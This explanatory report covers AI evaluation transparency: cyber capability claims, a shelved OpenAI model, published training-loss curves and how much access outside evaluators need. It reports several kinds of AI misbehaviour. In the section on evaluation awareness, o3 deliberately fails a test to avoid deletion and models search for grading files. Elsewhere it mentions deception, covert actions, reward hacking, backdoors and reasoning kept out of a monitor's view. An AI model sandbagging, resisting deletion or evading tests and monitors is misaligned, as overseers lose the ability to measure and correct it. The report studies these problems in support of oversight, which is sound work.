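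In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Chauvin, Barry and colleagues, 2026) examined all the public evidence its researchers could find. Sceptics had a reasonable argument that the capabilities were overhyped, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and its release had not led to a catastrophe. The review distinguished between finding a flaw in a program and writing an exploit (the code that uses the flaw to break in), two skills that the debate had mixed together.

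The public evidence was enough to establish Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the trend on exploits, which also put it well past GPT-5.5, but not to judge how good it was at finding flaws. The number of reported flaws rose sharply during Project Glasswing, but so did spending on the search. If a company spends $1 million with an old model and finds 100 flaws, then spends $10 million with a new one and finds 1,000, the cost per flaw is unchanged. The new model might still be better, since the easiest flaws tend to be found first, but these totals aren't enough to tell.

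Someone with access could settle this by giving both models the same programs and budget. Anthropic could publish the number of confirmed flaws per $1,000 for each model without describing any of them, which would help attackers very little.

Government testers had access that Epoch AI lacked. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text, and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But Quinn, a reporter for the trade publication DIGIT, notes that the institute could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Answering that question requires tests that resemble a real target as well as access to the model.

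Informed outsiders remained unsure. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the odds at "50/50", although his own organisation had made a video about how serious the model was. Anthropic argues that a model this capable could do serious harm while outsiders were examining it. That is a good reason to restrict the model, but a weaker one for leaving out the budget, the amount of human help and the results of older models on the same task.

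### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

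This is fairly strong evidence that the tests can affect a release. Delaying a flagship model is expensive, so OpenAI had little reason to invent a failure. Outsiders also learned roughly what kind of misbehaviour the tests found. But to judge whether the decision was right, they would need to know how often the model deceived testers, in how many trials, and how much deception the company was willing to accept.

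How much a passing result shows depends on the number of trials. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it deceives people in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. If testers run 500 conversations and see no deception, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, six times the limit. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, they would need about 3,000 conversations with no deception. If the company announces only that the model passed, outsiders can't tell which of these tests it ran.

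Outsiders also need to know whether the standard stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company may have fixed the problem, or the model may have passed a different set of tests, and readers can't tell which from the news of the earlier failure. OpenAI wrote that month, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. If it published a dated threshold before testing, readers could check whether the requirements had become stricter and whether the company had relaxed them for a particular model.

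A shelved release attracts attention, but if a model only just meets the standard and goes on sale, there may be no announcement to prompt questions. A company that decides not to sell a model may still let its own staff and agents use it.

OpenAI has a good reason not to publish the test conversations. Later models learn from text on the internet, and a model that has read the tests may recognise them and behave well only when it is being tested. That reason doesn't apply to the number of trials, the failure rate or the threshold. Publishing a failure rate could hurt the company if it led to unfair headlines, or if rivals used an easier test and looked better, but neither is a safety reason to withhold it.

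### Trend lines and replication

Forecasters need scores from the same test over several years, so when a test changes, someone has to run the old models again on the new version. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.0% on the original Humanity's Last Exam, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 46.8% on the revised one. A forecaster who compared those two scores would see a rise of almost 17 points, but the rise was eight or nine points on either version alone, and the rest came from corrections to the exam.

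Anyone with the questions and access to both models can make this comparison. If the test is private, only its holder can, and only until the developer withdraws the older model. A combined index can have the same weakness. Thezvi notes in *Claude Mythos #3* that Anthropic's report on Mythos uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a developer's version includes private benchmarks, outsiders can't recalculate it, and they can't place the result on the public trend line with much confidence.

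Openness lets outsiders repeat an evaluation, but they rarely do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a score. When more than one had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Many of those benchmarks are public, so secrecy can't be the main reason so few people repeat the tests. Still, the differences suggest that a score nobody has repeated deserves some caution, and outsiders can't repeat a private test.

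Test makers can preserve part of this value by publishing each model's result on each question while keeping the questions private. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* page covers 19 models and 1,792 questions, and shows whether the model answered correctly for 39% of the model-question pairs. The table would work just as well if code numbers replaced the questions. Researchers could use it to compare two models question by question. They could also look for questions that weak models get right and strong models get wrong, which often indicates an error in the answer key, and send the code numbers to the test maker.

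### Who gets to run the tests

Private tests favour organisations that can afford to make or buy them. A university department or a small developer could not easily pay for expert grading on the scale of OpenAI's GDPval, even if it graded only the public tasks. A small developer may also be unable to get its model onto a private leaderboard, however good the model is, because the test maker chooses which models to run.

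Exclusive access can also be a commercial advantage. OpenAI can compare its experimental models on FrontierMath's problems, but a rival that wanted to do the same would have to pay for a similar set.

Some buyers have nearly lost the right to test the AI products they license. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a leading law school that was about to license a new AI product when it found that the contract prohibited any "test or review". The school, which had experts in AI governance on its faculty, got the supplier to remove the restriction in last-minute negotiations. A smaller customer might not have noticed the clause or had the influence to change it. US federal agencies have more protection because, under procurement guidance, they should not sign contracts that would stop them from testing AI tools in high-stakes uses.

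Countries also differ in what they can check. Britain's AI Security Institute could test Mythos Preview before the public had access. A country with neither such an institute nor a company in Project Glasswing had to rely on what Anthropic and the British government chose to publish, even though its hospitals and banks run much of the same software.

Publishing the questions would solve only part of this problem. A poor university would still have to pay for computing power and expert graders, and publication would not give a foreign government access to a restricted model. Test makers could help more by running outside models on a private test for a standard fee, with free runs for academic groups. Epoch AI already promises the same terms to everyone who buys the checking programs for its Open Problems set. Governments with testing institutes could share their results on restricted models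 with governments that have none.

### What test makers have reason to withhold

Three reasons for withholding material are sound, and each applies to a different part of a test.

Publishing some tests would help attackers. A good biology test may ask how to fix a failed step in growing a dangerous virus, so its answer key would amount to a troubleshooting guide. Humanity's Last Exam avoided this by banning questions related to weapons of mass destruction, so its scores are of little use for judging the most serious biological risks. In cybersecurity, the danger depends on whether the software flaws used in a test have already been fixed. CVE-Bench can be open because it uses flaws that are already public. A test built on unfixed flaws should stay secret until the software's makers have fixed them and users have had time to install the updates.

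Publishing even a score can carry some risk. If a report shows that one model is much better than the others at virology, a would-be attacker learns which model to try. But customers, governments and biologists need the same information to prepare, and an attacker could learn much of it by trying several models. The risk is therefore a better reason to delay publishing a score until safeguards are in place than to withhold it permanently.

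Publishing some evaluations in full would reveal how a company works. The staff messages and documents behind Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads, for example, would give competitors a detailed account of how the company trains its models. The instructions for rating the tasks are much less sensitive, as is the rate at which human reviewers agree with Claude's ratings, if Anthropic has measured it. A company can also call a bad result "commercially sensitive" to avoid publishing it, but a competitor would learn little about training methods from knowing that a model failed 8% of its honesty tests.

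A published test becomes a training target. Humanity's Last Exam reports results separately for models released after the exam, because their developers had access to the questions. GPT-5, one of those models, scored 25.3%, while o1, which was released before the exam, scored 8.0%. Most of that difference may well be real progress, but the public scores alone can't prove it.

| Type of test | Reasonable to withhold | Possible to release |
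|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology | Questions, answers and laboratory details | The threat studied, number and format of questions, experts' scores, a harmless example |
| Cybersecurity | Unrepaired flaws and working exploits | Success rates, budgets and human help; the tasks themselves after repairs |
| Internal research | Messages, code and training methods | Task categories, rating instructions, checks on the raters |
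| Alignment | Test conversations | Number of trials, failure rates, thresholds and the dates they were set |
| General knowledge and coding | Questions still in use | Retired questions, a random sample, coded results for each question |

A random sample of test questions is more useful than a selected one. If a test maker publishes 50 of its 500 questions, chosen at random, and outsiders find errors in ten, the error rate in the rest is probably between about 10% and 33%. If the test maker chose its 50 best questions, outsiders would learn very little about the others. Publishing a random sample may be impossible for dangerous subjects, so an approved reviewer would have to examine one in private.

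### Reporting without the questions

Reporting standards list what developers should disclose. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed one such standard, STREAM, in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it report the threat each test is meant to represent, how the test was built and graded, how testers tried to get the model's best performance, how the model and a comparison group scored, and how the developer interpreted the results. The standard includes a three-page template.

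In an invented report, a developer gave a model 200 questions on laboratory troubleshooting, with safeguards off and web search on. The model answered 45% correctly, while 30 virologists averaged 30% on questions in their own specialities. The developer had decided in advance that a score above 40% would require stronger safeguards. These details would not help anyone grow a virus, but a critic could use them to argue that 30 virologists were too few, that the model should have had more attempts, or that a written test can't measure practical skill. The critic would have no basis for these arguments if the report said only that the model "did not raise significant concerns".

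Evaluation Cards, a 2026 format, covers all kinds of AI tests. Reuel and colleagues based it on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who make or use evaluations. Each record combines information about the benchmark, the model and the run, so a reader can trace a claim such as "99.4% on MATH" to the exact questions and scoring rule. It also shows who reported the result, which settings are missing and whether other organisations got a similar score. Researchers and policymakers see different versions of the same record.

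Most existing reports would leave large parts of such a record blank. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside groups supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers supplied none. Some details may be missing only from the databases the study used, which rely partly on volunteers. Still, a limit on answer length is not dangerous to publish and is probably not much of a trade secret.

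Both formats are voluntary. Reuel and colleagues collect most of their information automatically because earlier forms, which people had to fill in by hand, were not widely adopted. They also accept incomplete records, so a developer can leave out a failed test or a release threshold without being excluded. Automatic collection can copy only published information, so it misses any private test that nobody has mentioned.

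## What did outsiders learn when companies published their training loss?

Outsiders learned that pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, had sped up sharply at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. They also learned that each company had an unreleased model with a lower training loss than any model it sold. OpenAI published its figures on 22 November and Anthropic followed twelve days later. AI companies had rarely shared such figures before. Outsiders can now analyse the figures but cannot reproduce them.

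### What the figure measures

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text that the developer kept out of training. To calculate it, the developer takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages these values (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

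Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 80%, 25% and 50%. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.22, 1.39 and 0.69, and the loss is their average, 0.75. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which here is e^0.75, or about 2.1. This means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.1 equally likely tokens. The loss is also called log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of perplexity.

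On OpenAI's test text, GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 0.732. These losses mean that the models typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, 47% and 48%, respectively.

A developer can measure loss without an answer key or expert graders, and before the model has learned to follow instructions, which makes it useful for comparing experimental designs. Companies also have reason to hide it, because a rival that saw the figures would learn how well their data and training methods were working, and a sudden drop would suggest a new method worth looking for. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that publication would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but judged that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

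Anthropic had recently been much more guarded. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published on 5 November without most of its most informative evidence, because Anthropic had redacted details that could help other developers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, who had no inside knowledge, guessing that the missing evidence included loss figures. If so, Anthropic changed its mind about publishing such figures within a month, after a competitor had done so first.

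### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limit

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, plotted the loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 to the unreleased one. OpenAI measured them all on the same text from its own codebase. Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

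Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come from later stages of training, especially the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from about 155 in December 2025 to 174 in November 2026. That is about 21 points a year, one and a half times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives as the trend since September 2024. The sevenfold figure therefore doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast.

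The philosopher Toby Ord also questioned the curve itself, objecting that OpenAI had measured loss on code, while recent models train on more code than older ones did. Mowshowitz added that the test text was small, as OpenAI admits, and that OpenAI may not have corrected the chart for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models split text into tokens.

Pachocki wanted the figures to support an agreement between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal, under which developers would agree on a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not go past it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second system reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

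Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. If OpenAI's loss kept falling from the unreleased model's 0.732 at the recent rate, it would reach 0.70 in about February 2027 and 0.68 in late March. The companies would have very little time to negotiate a limit at that level.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Chinese technology site 机器之心 lists the values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then stayed there for two more versions. In 2026 it fell from 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released.

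The chart also includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November, with losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. The November model is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally. It scored 186.3 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2. At 14 points a year, that lead would equal about six months of progress. The conversion is rough because Anthropic's version gives recent models higher scores than Epoch AI does. Claude Fable 5, for example, scores 169.9 on Anthropic's version and about 162 on Epoch AI's.

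Anthropic's losses are much lower than OpenAI's, but this doesn't show that its models are better, because the companies measured loss on different text and their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 75. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.50. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would affect Anthropic sooner. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this problem if both companies used the same text.

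Percentage changes are a little easier to compare, because a constant difference in tokens per word cancels out. Loss fell by about 19% both from GPT-4o to OpenAI's unreleased November model and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Anthropic's. This is weak evidence that the two companies have progressed at a similar pace since mid-2024. It would be weaker still if either company had changed how it splits text into tokens between the two models without adjusting for it.

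### Similar loss, different ability

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own, partly because it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Models with nearly the same loss can end up with very different abilities:

| Model | Loss, on its developer's own text | Anthropic's capability score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
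| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

The losses and Anthropic's scores come from 机器之心. The last column gives Epoch AI's scores as an outside check. They are within two points of Anthropic's, so Kaplan's argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's private version of the index.

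A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. It also would not have slowed the company's progress from GPT-4o to o3. Over those eleven months, OpenAI gained 18 points on Epoch AI's index, faster than the general trend, with almost no change in loss.

OpenAI introduced reasoning models during that period, and they may have been an unusually large step. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models have gained since then without better pretraining. The analysis came out on 30 November, eight days after OpenAI's chart, and used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters.

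Because anyone can download these models, Ivanov could measure their losses directly. The test material came from nine datasets of web text, code and other writing, all more recent than the models' training data, and Ivanov adjusted the results for differences in how the models split text. The next step was to fit a simple equation:

capability score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The value of c measures how much better a model tends to be than one with the same loss released a year earlier. Ivanov found a gain of 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so capability at a fixed loss rose at 52% of the open-weight frontier's rate (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

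The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores, and the result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code or on other text. This weakens Ord's objection to OpenAI's use of code, although it doesn't resolve it for OpenAI's own models.

Nineteen models is a small sample, and Ivanov had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for the available machine. The estimated effect of release date also includes the effects of anything else that changed over time. For example, if developers trained newer open models more heavily on public benchmarks, scores would have risen at a fixed loss without a matching gain in ability. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, especially under a limit, when companies would have a strong reason to move money and researchers into the later stages of training. The 52% figure comes from a period when companies were free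 to improve both stages, and it could well be higher under a limit.

### How a limit could go wrong

A company could also make its loss look worse than necessary. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z and so never writes it. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z.

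A company could do the same thing less conspicuously. Suppose one token in every 1,000 is a rare symbol, and the model gives it a probability of 10^−40. That adds about 0.09 to the average loss, almost two-thirds of the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, and few customers would notice. An auditor who looked at the loss on each token would find this trick quickly. Other changes are harder to judge because a company might have honest reasons for them. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan mentions adjusting the last part of pretraining or adding other training goals, which could raise the loss without making the finished model weaker.

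Kaplan argues that a company could make its training loss worse with almost no harm to its business, because customers don't choose a model for its low loss. To lower its score on a broad capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Davidmanheim nevertheless thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives. Larsen and colleagues would rely on technical auditors who could read the training code and data, and give a suspicious model extra training to bring out hidden abilities.

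Kaplan also objects that a limit might make models more dangerous. If companies couldn't improve pretraining, they would probably put smaller models through more intensive reinforcement learning. In that kind of training, a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 机器之心 reports that faulty ones contributed to some of the company's recent alignment incidents.

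As evidence, Kaplan gave the results of automated alignment tests on four models with the same later training. The score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest pretraining, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the strongest. But Fable 5.2 also recognised most often that it was being tested, which may explain some of its better behaviour. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. I give it little weight because it covers four models from one company and doesn't show what happens when reinforcement learning becomes more intensive.

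OpenAI has a reason to worry more about pretraining. In *An Alien Mind*, a September essay, Pachocki (2026) warned that models with better pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but argues that monitors can improve along with the models. The published loss curves can't settle this disagreement because they don't measure how the models behave.

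Another danger, according to Larsen and colleagues, is that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, and a company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. They still think the limit would be better than nothing if a reasonable third party enforced it. In the post, Pachocki doesn't say who would enforce it.

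### What outsiders still can't check

If the companies keep publishing their training loss, outsiders can watch for changes in pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. A six-week delay would be hard to see in a chart with a few points a year, but a six-month pause should be visible.

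Outsiders would still have to trust the figures. OpenAI's test text is private, so outsiders can't measure other companies' models on it or find out whether it suits recent models unusually well. They also can't tell whether earlier OpenAI models wrote some of the code in it, which might make that code easier for later ones to predict.

Outsiders also can't tell how much of the improvement came from better methods rather than more computing power. Raschka wanted to see OpenAI's losses plotted against the computing power used in training. Anthropic has disclosed only that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. According to 机器之心, California and New York use that number as a threshold in their AI safety laws, so some of the most capable models may fall below it.

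In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let embedded evaluators monitor its internal metrics, and they could confirm that the company had calculated its losses correctly. Comparing losses across companies would require a shared test dataset, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily put together. Running the test would be harder, because the tester would need the raw pretrained model, and companies normally sell access only to the finished one.

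## How much access does an outside evaluator need?

An outside evaluator needs enough access to check the claim in question, and for most safety claims that is more than a customer gets. Anyone with an account can find out whether a model on sale readily gives dangerous advice, but not what it would do without its safeguards, whether the developer tested it properly, or what the developer is doing with models it hasn't released.

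### What each kind of access can establish

| Access to | Claim an evaluator could support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Ordinary users can't easily get help with X | What the model can do without its safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | The model can't reliably help with X even if its safeguards fail | Whether better prompts or more training would bring out the ability |
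| Raw reasoning | The model tried to do X and failed | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Fine-tuning | Someone who retrains the model still can't get help with X | Abilities that the evaluator's retraining didn't reach |
| Weights and internal activity | The model showed no internal sign of recognising the test | Whether the evaluator has read those signs correctly |
| Training records | Training didn't reward the model for deception | How the finished model behaves with customers |
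| Internal test results | The company's own test was sound | Tests that the company didn't disclose |
| Staff | The company followed its own rules for this release | What the staff don't know or won't discuss |

Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus. The public version refuses 90 and gets eight of the other ten right, so the model might be able to answer as few as eight or as many as 98. The evaluator then tries a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. If it gets 15 right, the developer has some basis for saying that the model can't help. If it gets 70 right, public safety depends on the safeguards, and the evaluator has to test those separately.

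A low score from the helpful-only version could still be misleading, because the prompt may have been poor or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Raw reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer, can help explain the score. If the reasoning contains the right answer but the final answer is wrong, the model did not fail for lack of knowledge.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples, can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. The evaluator has to keep the test answers out of those examples, or the model may learn them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning access as especially valuable for open-weight models and others that users can fine-tune, because an attacker could do the same.

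Access to a model's token probabilities can save an evaluator a lot of testing. If a model gives a particular forbidden answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see the probability of each token in that answer can multiply those probabilities to get the answer's overall probability almost at once. This method covers only one exact wording, and estimating the chance of the same answer in any wording takes more work.

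All these methods treat the model mainly as something that turns inputs into outputs. With white-box access, an evaluator can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The evaluator can train a probe, a simple program that learns, for example, which patterns of activations accompany lying. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the evaluator query the activations through a restricted interface. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

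Access to internal test results can mean anything from a brief assurance to the full transcripts. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results, but METR could not verify this from the statement alone. An auditor with a complete list of tests could repeat some of them. If four of a company's 40 tests were faulty, an auditor who repeated ten at random would have about a 70% chance of including at least one faulty test. That figure does not hold if the company chooses the ten or leaves tests off the list.

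Interviews with staff can show how a company applies its written rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. An auditor who read only the review policy would probably have missed this.

### Access levels and assurance levels

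Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are asked to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each adding to the one before. The proposal covers tests for dangerous capabilities, and matching the levels to the Code is their own interpretation.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | What the evaluator may conclude |
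|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query the model, including earlier versions and versions without safeguards; read raw reasoning | System prompt, outline of training data, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | There are no obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses |
| AL2 | Fine-tune the model; see token probabilities and the safety filters' responses | Methods of internal tests, settings for tools | Targeted attempts to bring out a danger or defeat a safeguard failed |
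| AL3 | Examine and change internal activity | Full internal test reports, detailed breakdown of training data, rules for staff access | A deeper search found no hidden danger, and the company's reported results hold up |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large gains in capability, and AL3 for models whose release depends on the results. They think developers could provide AL2 now without serious security risks.

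Evaluators get at least 20 business days under AL1 and AL2, and longer under AL3. But Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluation can therefore fall short of the lowest level even when evaluators have good access to the model. In a week, they can run tests they already have, but they can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. They also get less use out of extra documents because they have little time to read them.

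Access to information doesn't fully replace access to the model. Charnock and colleagues point out, for example, that black-box testers would struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently) even if they had the whole training dataset.

Brundage and colleagues classify entire audits by how much confidence they justify. Their four AI Assurance Levels cover the company as well as the model:

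| Level | Length | What an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | The company's capability tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rule | Faults in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
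| AAL-3 | Years | The company has not hidden any training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The company kept to a limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Unknown methods of evasion; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, they base their conclusions on evidence they have checked themselves, partly through interviews and by repeating a sample of tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, partly because AAL-4 relies on cryptographic and hardware checks that are not ready. They call their cost estimates very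 uncertain.

To provide a high level of assurance about an AI developer, an evaluator needs broad access across the company as well as deep access to its models. An evaluator might spend two months studying every activation in one model without learning that the company is using a more capable one.

### When models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can distort tests of both capability and propensity. A model that recognises a test might sandbag (deliberately do badly to hide an ability) or act more cautiously than it would with a customer.

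Suppose a model deceives users in 5% of conversations it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, an evaluator will measure a deception rate of 1.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%). If it never mistakes real users for testers, it will deceive them in 5% of conversations. Running more of the same tests would make the 1.8% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

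There is good evidence that models can recognise tests, and some evidence that this changes what they do. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test and found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers but submitted enough wrong ones to fail. This shows that sandbagging is possible, though few real evaluations include such a note. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models have also searched for the files used to grade them.

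O'Brien also cites tests by the AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed this awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, because a model that labeled every conversation a test would score 100%. The fall in disclosure is more worrying for evaluators who rely on reading the model's reasoning.

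In work with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited o3's reasoning to see whether awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. When the researchers removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they added such passages in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues from results like these that black-box testing is no longer enough to judge whether people could lose control of a model.

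This is strong evidence that awareness affected o3's behaviour, because the researchers changed the reasoning and then measured the result. However, a model may notice that someone has tampered with its text, which could weaken the method. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether frontier models can detect such tampering, since many safety tests depend on inserted or edited text.

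Apollo Research's case for reading activations relies mainly on Anthropic's own tests. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's probes found signs of unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned it at a rate of 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with this awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Probes can give false alarms, and suppressing one pattern may disturb others, so an outside evaluator would need to repeat these experiments to know how far to trust them.

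Apollo Research makes three requests:

- Outside evaluators should get raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and access to activations.
- If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of testing, outside evaluators should be able to do so too.
- More generally, outsiders should get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

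The last request is the most useful because it is easy to check, would adapt as methods change, and doesn't require settling in advance which white-box methods work. Apollo Research has an interest in the outcome, since it does this kind of testing, but the argument predates most of the evidence on awareness. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) called for evaluators to look inside models to understand why they behave as they do.

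### When models recognise the tester

A model may also behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study of this effect with Transluce, an AI research lab. They showed Claude models 280 user identities through Claude Code, a programming tool that gives the model the user's email address. The identities were in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans.

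The average effects were small. When the user was a well-known AI figure rather than an ordinary person, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would really act the way it chose to in a dilemma. It was also 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems, and it graded other answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The invented AI employees produced smaller changes in the same direction.

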